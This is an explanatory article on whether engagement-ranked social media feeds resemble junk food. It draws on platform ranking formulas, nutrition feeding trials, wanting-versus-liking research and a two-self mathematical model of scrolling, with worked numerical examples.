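# Engaging but harmful content: the junk-food comparison for recommender systems, and when enjoyment and value go together

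## What does it mean to call a feed junk food?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items for a particular person from a collection far too large for anyone to look through. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, line up the next video on YouTube and choose the films on a Netflix home page. On social media, most of them put first whatever the user is most likely to click on, watch, like or reply to. Such actions are called engagement, a term that covers any user behavior a platform can observe, including how long a visit lasts. Ordering content by the engagement it will probably get from a particular user is called engagement-based ranking.

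Critics of that rule often compare its results to junk food. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, Sataua (2026) interviewed one of them, Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who has advised Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Magid used to compare social media to chocolate rather than to cigarettes, the more common comparison, because he thought it had real benefits and that the risk came from excess. He now says recommendation algorithms complicate the comparison, because they work like a grocery store that delivers more chocolate whenever it notices the supply running low. "It encourages gluttony," he said. But Magid had also tried chronological order for his own Facebook feed. He found it boring and went back to the algorithm, which he thought was doing him some good.

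### How a feed ranks by engagement

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the procedure. The system first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates, because scoring every post for every user would take far too long. It then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. It treats users as similar mainly when they have engaged with similar posts in the past, so it can predict that someone will watch a clip without any account of why. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos generates more than half a million data points for these predictions. Finally, the system sorts the candidates, shows the top ones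 and logs what the user does, which it uses in the next round of predictions.

X (2026) has published code for its For You feed, and the scoring step there is easy to follow. A model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

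score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. In an invented example, a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A taunt about a politician has chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. The taunt ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and more would report it. If a reply had weight 1 instead, the photograph would score 0.06 and the taunt −0.03, so the photograph would rank higher.

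Platforms have had to make such choices, and some have gone badly. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails, and then moved to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like. The company found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. A measure of "engagement" therefore always depends on somebody's decision about which actions count and how much.

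### Why platforms read engagement as a sign of what people want

Platforms rely on engagement partly for practical reasons. A platform may want contented users or higher revenue, but neither goal helps a program decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement can be measured for every post, while asking people directly produces far less data. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on completed watches instead of ratings and surveys because they had far more data on completed watches.

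Platforms also have a financial incentive to increase engagement. *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), a guide for judges that is critical of the platforms, describes the advertising business as having two inputs, time and behavioural data, and more engagement supplies both. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies reward their product teams for short-term gains in use. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) also reports that in experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, people with the ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention, meaning they are more likely to return on later days.

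All this rests on revealed preference, the assumption in economics that what people choose shows what they want. If a shopper walks past the apples and buys pears at the same price, an economist infers that the shopper prefers pears, without asking why. This is attractive because nobody else has to decide what is good for the shopper. Narayanan imagines someone proposing to a Facebook engineer that posts about a user's career should rank a little higher during office hours. The engineer might ask who Facebook is to decide that, and argue that people may secretly want to goof off at work, in which case the algorithm will let them, and that if they want career posts, the algorithm will learn that too.

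The other source of evidence is stated preference, what people say they want when asked. The two conflict when someone says in a survey that they want less celebrity gossip and then watches forty minutes of it. Ranking based on engagement alone uses the viewing and ignores the survey answer.

### Engagement, enjoyment, value and harm

Arguments about feeds often confuse engagement, enjoyment, value and harm. Engagement is behaviour. Enjoyment is how pleasant the content feels while the user is consuming it. Value is the benefit the user gets from it, as they would judge it on reflection, though whether their judgement should be final is open to dispute. Harm is damage to the user or to other people. It is more than a lack of value, since a dull clip can have little value without harming anyone.

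A video can be valuable to a user and still get little engagement. In a plain-language summary of the research behind the junk-food comparison, Raghavan (2022) describes a user who needs something explained. The user watches a short, clear tutorial video and leaves. Engagement is very low and value is high, with presumably moderate enjoyment and no harm to anybody. If the user instead had to work through a string of confusing videos to reach the same understanding, engagement would go up and the user would be worse off. A platform that judged by watch time would prefer the confusing videos.

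Other kinds of content separate the four differently. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. People engage with these posts without enjoying them, or at least without enjoyment that they admit to. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues dispute the word because ranking systems encourage creators to make such posts. Narayanan gives the example of an angry video that someone enjoys in the moment and regrets later, which has engagement and enjoyment without value.

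A different kind of harm falls on people other than the user. Narayanan observes that people who consume election misinformation may love it, while the damage falls on everyone who has to live with the result. Platforms are poorly placed to detect this harm because they usually test a change by giving it to some users and comparing them with users who did not get it. Damage to a democracy affects both groups, so the comparison shows no difference.

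Taken strictly, the junk-food comparison is about how a user's engagement and enjoyment relate to the value that user gets from a feed. Harm to third parties is a separate issue. A feed can be junk food without causing such harm, and a post can cause it even when readers get exactly what they would want on reflection.

### The bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the most careful version of the comparison in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They describe a party guest who nearly empties a bowl of potato chips without noticing, and ask whether the host should refill it.

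A guest who empties a bowl of chips may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away but will keep eating if it comes back full. The host can't tell which, because the host sees only how many chips are gone. A well-meaning host who treats the empty bowl as a request for more will please the first kind of guest and make things worse for the second.

An empty salad bowl is decent evidence that the guests wanted salad, since people generally have to decide to keep eating it, and the host can refill the bowl with little worry. An empty chip bowl is weaker evidence because people reach for more chips before they have considered whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues later turn this into a model of a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. A sensible host still doesn't ban chips, since people do like them and the foods that are hard to stop eating may differ from person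 to person. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some guests have trouble stopping with nuts and others have none.

The host in the example makes this mistake despite being kind. Much criticism of social media assumes that platforms give users poor content because it is profitable, and perhaps they do, but a platform that cared only about its users' well-being would make the same mistake if it measured well-being by consumption. The comparison is imperfect because no host can engineer a chip to suit each guest, whereas a platform can come close to doing so by choosing from a vast amount of content. Costello and colleagues make a similar point with a grocery store whose shelves rearrange themselves around each shopper, so that the candy aisle grows longer for someone who lingers in it.

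Content is like junk food when more engagement goes with less value, and like salad when more engagement goes with more value. The question for any feed is which of these correlations holds for which content.

### Why one overall figure can mislead

A small invented example shows what goes wrong when we drop the second half of that question. A correlation ranges from −1 (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise together in a straight line). Suppose a platform has three gossip clips and three science clips. Within each kind, viewers watch one clip for two minutes, one for four and one for six. On reflection, they would value the clips as follows.

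| Minutes watched | Value of gossip clip | Value of science clip | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

Among the gossip clips, the correlation between watch time and value is −1, so the longer a clip holds people, the less it is worth to them. Among the science clips, it is +1. Across all six clips, it is 0, because the average value is 3.5 at every watch time. Engagement predicts value perfectly once the type of clip is known, but an analyst with only the pooled figure would report that the two are unrelated.

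The error affects ranking. A rule that always shows the longest-watched clip instead of the shortest-watched one raises a science viewer's value from 4 to 6 and lowers a gossip viewer's from 3 to 1. With equal numbers of each viewer, the average stays the same, so the rule would look harmless in a survey of everyone.

The zero correlation also depends on the mix of clips. Adding a second copy of each science clip raises the pooled correlation to about +0.17, while doubling the gossip clips instead lowers it to about −0.17. Two studies of the same platform could therefore find correlations with opposite signs because they sampled different content, even if both calculated them correctly. The platform normally has only the data in the first column of the table, so it has to get the values from somewhere else or guess them.

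### Two simple views and a third

One view is that engagement shows what people want. Zuckerberg expressed it to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. He said the company had moved away from goals for time spent and that he believed in the "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Associated Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial*, 2026). Its supporters can point to the retention experiments, and to people like Magid who leave the ranked feed and then return. They expect engagement and value to be positively correlated almost everywhere.

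The opposite view is that engagement is addiction and heavy use is its symptom. The plaintiff in the same trial, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said that early use of social media had addicted her and worsened her depression. When her lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive, he replied, "I don't think that applies here." Meta's lawyers did not dispute that she had struggled, but they denied that Instagram was a substantial cause and pointed to her turbulent home life. In March the jury found against Meta and Google and awarded her $6 million (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

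Regulators have taken a similar view to the jury's. In July, the European Commission found that Facebook and Instagram hook their users by design (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 American states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Someone who applies the addiction view to feeds in general, and to adults as well as children, expects the correlation to be negative.

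Kleinberg and colleagues hold that whether a feed is junk food depends on its content. "Social media can be like potato chips or it can be like salad," they write, and they think it wrong both to ignore the addictive pull of online content and to assume that all of it is addictive. Raghavan contrasts celebrity news with science videos, which a platform might push equally hard with quite different results for the people watching. This third view is harder to test than the other two, because any correlation will fit it unless somebody can say beforehand which content is like potato chips.

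## Does the comparison hold for food itself?

Comparing a feed to junk food assumes that people eat more junk food than is good for them, and that the amount they eat is a poor guide to how much they enjoy it. Since 2019, nutrition researchers have published feeding trials that test both assumptions.

### Eating more without enjoying it more

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes the first randomized trial of ultra-processed food, a category of industrial products that includes sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals. Twenty adults lived for four weeks on a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The meals on both diets offered similar amounts of calories, sugar, fibre and salt. Staff served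 participants about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

Participants did not report enjoying the ultra-processed food much more. Average pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by 4.8 points out of 100, which with twenty people could easily be chance. But they may not have liked the diets equally, since the standard error was 3.1 points and a true gap of ten points would also fit the data. Ratings of hunger and fullness were similar, but people ate the ultra-processed meals considerably faster. Hall and colleagues suggest that people eat softer food before their bodies have registered that they are full. They also point out that the solid food on the ultra-processed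 diet had about 85% more calories per gram. The full menus had matching calories per gram only because the ultra-processed one included drinks with added fibre.

Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested eating speed directly by giving 41 adults in the Netherlands two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed. One diet consisted of foods with textures that people eat slowly, and the other of foods with textures that people eat fast. Portion sizes, variety and calories per gram were the same, and participants rated how much they liked each meal after a first bite. Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and differences in liking did not explain the gap. The fast diet contained more fat, but in their analysis this did not explain the gap either. Of all the trials, this is the clearest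 case of people eating more without liking the food more, and it points to texture as the cause, since both diets were ultra-processed.

The largest of these trials had a less clear-cut result. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that delivered food to the homes of 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese. They were assigned to eat a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, both following official British advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. But they rated the flavour and taste of the minimally processed food lower, so they may have eaten less of it partly because they enjoyed it less. They also found it more trouble to prepare. Ten people dropped out while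 on the minimally processed diet, and nobody dropped out while on the ultra-processed one.

Other results suggest that particular properties of the food cause overeating. Nestle (2024), who writes the blog *Food Politics*, reports a trial with a difference of 813 calories a day, which its investigators attributed to less chewing. Hall has since run a second ward trial with several versions of the ultra-processed diet. He told Liebman, for the magazine *Nutrition Action*, that the first half of the participants ate about 1,000 extra calories a day when the diet was high in both calories per gram and "hyperpalatable" foods, but did not overeat when it was low in both. Hyperpalatable foods combine fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. These are interim figures, and in October 2025 Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analysing the data.

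One trial mostly found no lasting effect on appetite. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a comparison diet, in amounts fixed to keep their weight steady. After each diet, they ate freely from a buffet. As a group, they ate no more after the ultra-processed diet than after the other. In an exploratory analysis, only those aged 18 to 21 ate more, and that subgroup was very small. All this evidence is short-term. According to the review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, the feeding trials included roughly 10 to 55 people and lasted between two days and eight weeks.

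Pleasure still matters to how much people eat. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, an analysis of how such foods affect appetite, notes that intake rises with palatability, and also lists intake among the usual measures of palatability, along with ratings of pleasantness. A researcher who relies on intake as the measure can never find that people ate more than they enjoyed, because it counts eating as enjoyment. A platform that treats watch time as a sign of enjoyment has the same problem.

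Which diet people eat more of also depends on whether food is measured by calories or by weight. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the solid food people ate at meals in Hall's first trial. By calories, people ate about 15% more on the ultra-processed diet. By weight, they ate 57% more on the unprocessed one, an extra 726 grams a day, much of it fruit and vegetables, and all twenty participants showed this pattern. Someone who measured only weight would have concluded that the unprocessed food was harder to stop eating. Two feeds can likewise rank differently by minutes watched, clips opened or likes.

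### Wanting and liking

Neuroscience offers one explanation of how people could consume more without enjoying it more. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, separates liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from wanting, the motivation to get it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues assumed the two always went together, and that most of their field thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. His group tested the dopamine theory on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer wanted food and would starve with it in front of them, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues, a sign that they still liked it.

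According to Berridge, thirty years of results in animals and fifteen years of findings in humans support the distinction between wanting and liking. The best human example is addiction. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a psychology review, describes addicts who still want a drug extremely strongly long after it has stopped giving them pleasure. The same review says that wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, so addiction is an exception and a poor guide to how people respond to most things.

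Wanting is also hard to measure in people. Experimenters often infer it from how much someone consumes or how hard they will work for a reward. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* warns that such measures confuse the motive with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Experimenters can instead ask people how much they want something, but this raises the usual doubts about self-report. Some neuroscientists also doubt that wanting and liking are fundamentally separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory that the two have a common source, because the brain specifies a reward once, and this makes an animal both work for the reward and feel pleasure on getting it.

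The evidence that people want food they do not much like is thinner for ordinary eating than popular accounts of dopamine suggest. The results of the food trials don't depend on this idea either. Hall's participants reported no more hunger on the diet that made them overeat, and texture was enough to make people eat different amounts on Forde's two diets. The trial by Dicken and colleagues gives the idea some support, since people gained more control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet. On a feed, somebody may keep scrolling because of a craving, or only because the next clip starts before they have thought about stopping. A pause between clips might do little against a craving but be enough for someone who just hadn't thought about stopping.

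### Does unhealthy food taste better?

The trials compare how much people eat with how much they enjoy the food. The junk-food comparison also implies that what tastes good is bad for you.

Many people believe that unhealthy food tastes better, and the belief can affect what they taste. In four experiments reported in *The Unhealthy = Tasty Intuition and Its Effects on Taste Inferences*, Raghunathan, Naylor and Hoyer (2006) varied how healthy a food sounded. The less healthy it sounded, the better people expected it to taste and the more they enjoyed eating it. Raghunathan traces the research to McDonald's McLean, a lower-fat burger that had done better in blind taste tests but was withdrawn within a year. He suspects that the name made customers expect a worse burger, and that this expectation made it taste worse to them.

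When people rate real products, though, they tend to expect the ones that seem healthier to taste better. In *Practicing the (Un)Healthy=Tasty Intuition*, Haasova and Florack (2019) showed 511 shoppers in Austria and Germany a random selection of snacks and soft drinks from a supermarket's online shop. Each person rated 40 products, once for how healthy they seemed and once for how tasty. Across more than 20,000 pairs of ratings, the correlation was +0.43. For drinks, each extra point of healthiness on a ten-point scale went with about half a point more expected taste. For snacks, which included chips as well as nuts and dried fruit, the figure was 0.29 points. A second study of 257 Austrians found nearly the same result, using different scales for the two questions so that people's habits in filling out rating scales could not inflate it.

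But these shoppers judged the food by its packaging, without tasting it, and used their own ideas of what is healthy. A familiar brand or an attractive box can raise both ratings, as Haasova and Florack argue. The +0.43 therefore shows that people don't apply the rule "unhealthy means tasty" when they judge one product at a time, but it doesn't show that nutritious food tastes better.

The correlation is much weaker in restaurant reviews, which people normally write after eating. Kunz, Pivecka and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing is misbelieving*, calculate it as +0.08 from an earlier collection of reviews, which is almost no relation. They also show how the belief that unhealthy food tastes better could arise without any basis in taste. In one experiment, some participants saw 45 meals from an imaginary restaurant, each with a health rating and a taste rating. Of the 30 unhealthy meals, 20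 were tasty, as were 10 of the 15 healthy ones. The chance of a tasty meal was two in three either way, but participants tended to think the unhealthy food tasted better, apparently because both unhealthy and tasty meals were common. When healthy meals were more common, the belief shifted in their favour.

Experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. The University of Vienna's *Why do people still believe that unhealthy food tastes better?* (2026) summarises four further experiments with nearly 1,000 people. Participants kept choosing the kind of food they already expected to enjoy. When most of the food was good, they were usually satisfied, so they had little reason to try anything else and kept their mistaken belief. An engagement-based ranking could preserve the same kind of error, because it learns mainly from items it has already shown.

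The evidence on food does not support the idea that more enjoyable foods are generally less beneficial. The measured correlations between enjoyment and benefit range from about zero to moderately positive. These figures are averages over many products, though, so there may still be particular foods that people enjoy and would be better off without.

### Information as food, before recommender systems

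Critics compared media to food long before anyone studied feeds. In 1961 Newton Minow, chair of the American broadcasting regulator, told television executives that if parents and teachers followed the ratings, children would have "a steady diet of ice cream, school holidays, and no Sunday school." He was objecting to using audience size to measure what is good for an audience. In the 1980s the media researcher Carl Jensen popularised the term "junk food news" for trivial stories that crowd out important ones.

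Clay Johnson developed the comparison in his book *The Information Diet* (2012). Johnson, who had co-founded the firm behind Barack Obama's 2008 online campaign, disliked the phrase "information overload". He argued that nobody blames obesity on food overload, and that the problem with information is likewise overconsumption of the wrong kind. Publishers turn out cheap stories that confirm what readers already think, much as food companies sell cheap fat, salt and sugar. His remedy was largely for readers to choose their sources deliberately and watch how much time they spend. This advice works less well for a feed than for websites readers pick themselves, because the feed's software does most of the picking and learns from every lapse.

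### Where the comparison breaks

Unhealthy food mainly harms the person who eats it, but content can also harm people who never see it. A teacher can lose her job over a false rumour, for example, even if she has never opened the app on which it spread. Producing food does harm other people, since agriculture accounts for about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases, as Hall told Liebman. But content often harms others through what people believe or do after consuming it, so content that suited every reader could still be bad for the people around them.

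Content also has no agreed equivalent of a nutrient. Nutritionists can argue about ultra-processed food because they share measures such as calories, grams of fibre and eating speed. Their categories are still rough. When two of Forde's coders independently sorted foods by degree of processing, they disagreed about 7% of the breakfast items and 9% of the dinner items, and critics call the classification imprecise. Videos have no ingredient list to sort them by. Their length, topic and tone are easy to record, but there is no accepted finding on how much of any of them is too much.

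The amount of content also makes it harder to study than food. Hall's trial repeated a seven-day menu, and Haasova and Florack drew on 429 products. A large platform receives far more new items than that every minute, some in formats that did not exist a year earlier. If a researcher established that one kind of video was bad for people, creators might have switched to other kinds before the study was published.

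The most important difference for the junk-food argument is what the supplier can know. A restaurant can work out the calories in a lasagne before anyone orders it, and the answer is the same for every customer. Inspecting a video can't show how valuable it is, because that depends on the viewer. A tutorial on changing a tyre is worth a great deal to a driver with a flat and nothing to one who changed a tyre yesterday. The party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example can tell chips from salad by looking at the bowl, but the platform in their model observes only how long people stayed, and has to guess whether it served the equivalent of chips or salad.

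## How can a longer visit leave a user worse off?

Kleinberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. Posts or videos arrive one at a time, and two selves within the user react to each. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, responds to what is on the screen without looking ahead. The reflective self, system 2, thinks about the whole visit, including the parts it won't control. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants.

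The impulsive self acts first. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self decides only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, so someone who has had enough may keep scrolling for a while. Economists have used two-self models since at least 1981, when Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published an economic theory of self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues add a platform that chooses the content and learns only from what the user does.

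### Moreishness, span, value and the outside option

Four numbers describe a feed and the person using it.

- Moreishness, written p, is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next one without a decision. If p is 0.8, the next clip starts four times out of five before the user has thought about stopping.
- Span, written q, measures how long the reflective self goes on getting value from this type of content within one visit. After each item, there is a probability q that it still has something to gain and a probability 1 − q that it is done. Weather forecasts have a very low span because one is usually enough.
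- Value per item, written v, is what an item is worth on average while the reflective self is still interested. Once it is done, further items are worth nothing.
- The outside option, written W, is what the user would have got from spending the time one item takes elsewhere, perhaps asleep or with a friend. Only the ratio of v to W affects the user's choices, so W can be set at 1 and value measured in multiples of it.

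Enjoyment is not one of the model's four quantities. The closest is the impulsive self's reaction, p. On a conference poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues describe that self as wanting to stay as long as it is entertained. But p measures only whether the person continues, so it could reflect wanting as easily as liking, in Berridge's terms.

### The two phases of a visit

In the first phase of a visit, the reflective self still benefits from the feed. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − q) items. Each is worth v and uses time worth W, so the first phase yields (v − W)/(1 − q) on average. The impulsive self often makes the decisions during this phase too, but this doesn't change the result because both selves want to continue.

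The second phase starts when the reflective self is done. It will leave at the first opportunity, but with probability p the last item has already drawn in the impulsive self, and the user consumes an unwanted item. Each unwanted item leads to another with the same probability, so the expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p). The user loses W on each of them and gains nothing.

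Adding the two phases together gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected net value is negative, the user doesn't open it, so the visit's length and net value are both zero.

The unwanted items lengthen the visit but reduce its net value. A platform that measures only length can't tell how many of the items the user wanted. If p were zero, users would see no unwanted items, and a visit that grew longer only because of greater span would leave the user better off. Engagement would then be a reasonable sign of what people want.

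### When only the temptation changes

If an item is worth 3, the outside option is worth 1 and span is 0.5, the user wants two items on average, for a net value of 4. Suppose the platform then makes its content more moreish but otherwise no better or worse.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Expected length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
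| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | – | – | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

Visits triple in length while their net value falls to zero. Just beyond 0.8, the user stops coming. A platform that tested this in a series of experiments would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, apparently without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues call this sudden quitting going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

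They also prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest visits always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. As long as the user gets positive net value from a visit, the platform can make the content slightly more moreish and lengthen the visit without losing them. It can no longer do this once the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away.

These figures are averages, and individual visits vary a good deal. If every wanted item is worth exactly 3, the average visit at p = 0.5 is worth 3, but about 7% of visits end in a loss. At p = 0.8, about 38% end in a loss. So a person can regret many of their visits without having been wrong to make them.

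Now suppose the platform starts from the same feed, with p at zero, but improves its content instead, raising span from 0.5 to 0.67 and value per item from 3 to 3.17. The expected length goes from 2 items to 3, as it did when p rose to 0.5. Net value rises from 4 to 6.5, whereas the added temptation cut it to 3. The two changes look the same in the platform's data on average visit length.

### When temptation comes with value

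The quality that makes a clip hard to leave may also make it worth watching. If a science presenter tells better jokes, viewers probably enjoy the current video more and have more reason to watch the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues model such cases with a single parameter, z, that raises both moreishness and value per item. Suppose p = z and v = 2 + 2z, with span still at 0.5 and the outside option still at 1.

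| z | Value per item | Expected length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.84 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 0 |

Longer visits are better for the user up to z = 0.5, where the feed is like salad, and worse beyond that, where the same feed is like junk food. The platform still sets z to about 0.84, where visits are longest and the user again gets no value.

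Net value rises and then falls as temptation increases, because the gain from better items stays steady while the harm from unwanted ones grows faster and faster. Raising z by 0.01 makes each of the two wanted items worth 0.02 more, so the user gains 0.04 at any z. But the user also loses about 0.01 to extra unwanted items near z = 0, about 0.04 near 0.5 and about 0.16 near 0.75. If the appeal had added much less value (v = 2 + 0.4z, for example), any temptation would have lowered net value. With greater span, the user could benefit from more temptation, because there would be more wanted items to improve.

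Value per item rises all the way down the table. People surveyed during the part of a visit they wanted would rate the more appealing clips higher, even in the range where the feed as a whole was doing them less and less good. The decline appears only in a measure that covers the entire visit and counts what else the user could have done with the time.

### The two ways engagement and value come apart

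Kleinberg and colleagues then ask what can go wrong in general, for any range of content a platform might have. They compare the content that would give the user the highest net value with the content that would keep the user longest. If these differ, so that each really is better on its own measure, at least one of two things must be true of the content that keeps the user longest:

- it has higher moreishness, or
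- it has greater span and lower value per item.

If the content that keeps the user longest is no more moreish than content that would leave them better off, it doesn't lead them to consume more unwanted items. The extra length of the visit must then come from items they want, which means the content has greater span. Since the user wants more of the items and wastes no more time, but still ends up with less value overall, each item must be worth less.

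Content with a greater span and lower value can leave users worse off even without temptation. For example, suppose a concise tutorial has a value of 5 per item and a span of 0.2, a rambling video series on the same subject has a value of 2 and a span of 0.75, and p is zero for both. The tutorial takes 1.25 items on average and has a net value of 5. The series takes 4 items on average and has a net value of 4. A platform that maximises visit length will choose the series, and its users will stay more than three times as long without losing control. Pauses and time limits would not help them, because they want to watch every item.

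This example depends on what else the user could be doing, so two users who want the same thing from a video can differ over whether its length is a fault. Before subtracting what the user's time is worth elsewhere, the series delivers more than the tutorial (8, against 6.25). It comes out worse only because it takes longer. For a person whose outside option is worth less than about 0.64, such as someone stuck in a waiting room, the rambling series is the better choice.

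Whether engagement is a good guide to value also depends on which kind the platform counts. The poster by Kleinberg and colleagues gives calculus tutorials as a case where behaviour is a good guide, since the tutorial with the most views might well be the best. That is plausible for views, but ranking by minutes watched could favour a tutorial that takes longer than it needs to.

### When maximising engagement does little harm

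If engagement can go wrong in only two ways, content that rules out both should be safe. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it nearly is. Suppose that no item has moreishness above some small number α, and that the value of every item lies within β of a typical value v₀. Let L be the expected length of the visit that would be best for the user. Then a platform that maximises engagement costs the user at most

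2βL + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

in net value, compared with the best it could have done. The first part covers the chance that the platform picks items of slightly lower value. Since the user loses a little on each item, this part grows with the length of the visit. The second part covers the remaining temptation.

For example, suppose every item is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, moreishness never exceeds 0.05, and the best visit is 4 items long with a net value of 8. The first part of the maximum loss is then 0.8 and the second is about 0.16, so maximising engagement leaves the user with at least 7.04, or 88% of the best possible result. If items instead range from 2 to 4 in value and moreishness can reach 0.5, the maximum loss is 12. That exceeds the best visit's net value of 8, so the user is no longer guaranteed any benefit.

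The platform can't check either condition from visit lengths alone, because both concern things it can't see. Both are also fairly restrictive. The condition on value excludes any collection in which some items are much better than others, and those differences are presumably why people want a recommender system. But a feed can fail this condition and still be safe. In the earlier example where quality improved, value and span rose together, and the longest visits would have been the best ones no matter how much the items differed.

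### Mixed feeds

Real feeds mix many kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a platform draws each item at random from several sources, the user behaves as if every item came from one source whose moreishness, span and value are the weighted averages of the originals.

The net value of a mixed feed can be much higher than the average of its parts' net values. Suppose that science clips and gossip clips both have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, but that moreishness is 0 for science and 0.9 for gossip. A feed of pure science would have a net value of 4. A feed of pure gossip would have a net value of −5, so nobody would open it. An equal mixture would have an average moreishness of 0.45 and a net value of about 3.2, far above −0.5, the average for the two pure feeds. The science clips give the reflective self regular chances to leave, which prevents the long unwanted runs that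 cause most of the harm.

A platform that maximises engagement would go further and raise the share of gossip until average moreishness reached 0.8, at 89% gossip and 11% science. That is just enough science to keep the user coming back, and the net value is zero. Somebody who inspected this feed would find worthwhile clips and users who sincerely valued them.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat break reminders as another source to mix into the feed. A break has hardly any value or pull, and its span is high because it doesn't satisfy the user's wish for content. In the feed with p = 0.8, a platform could randomly replace one item in ten with a blank pause. If we keep span at 0.5 for simplicity, expected length falls from 6 to about 4.6 and net value rises from 0 to about 0.8. In a feed with no temptation, the same pauses would only waste the user's time. A platform might use such differences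 to find out which kind of content it has.

### Do people foresee their own scrolling?

The reflective self in the model is aware of its own weakness and knows what a visit will be worth on average, even if it doesn't know p or q. Under this assumption, users avoid feeds that are bad for them, so expected net value never falls below zero.

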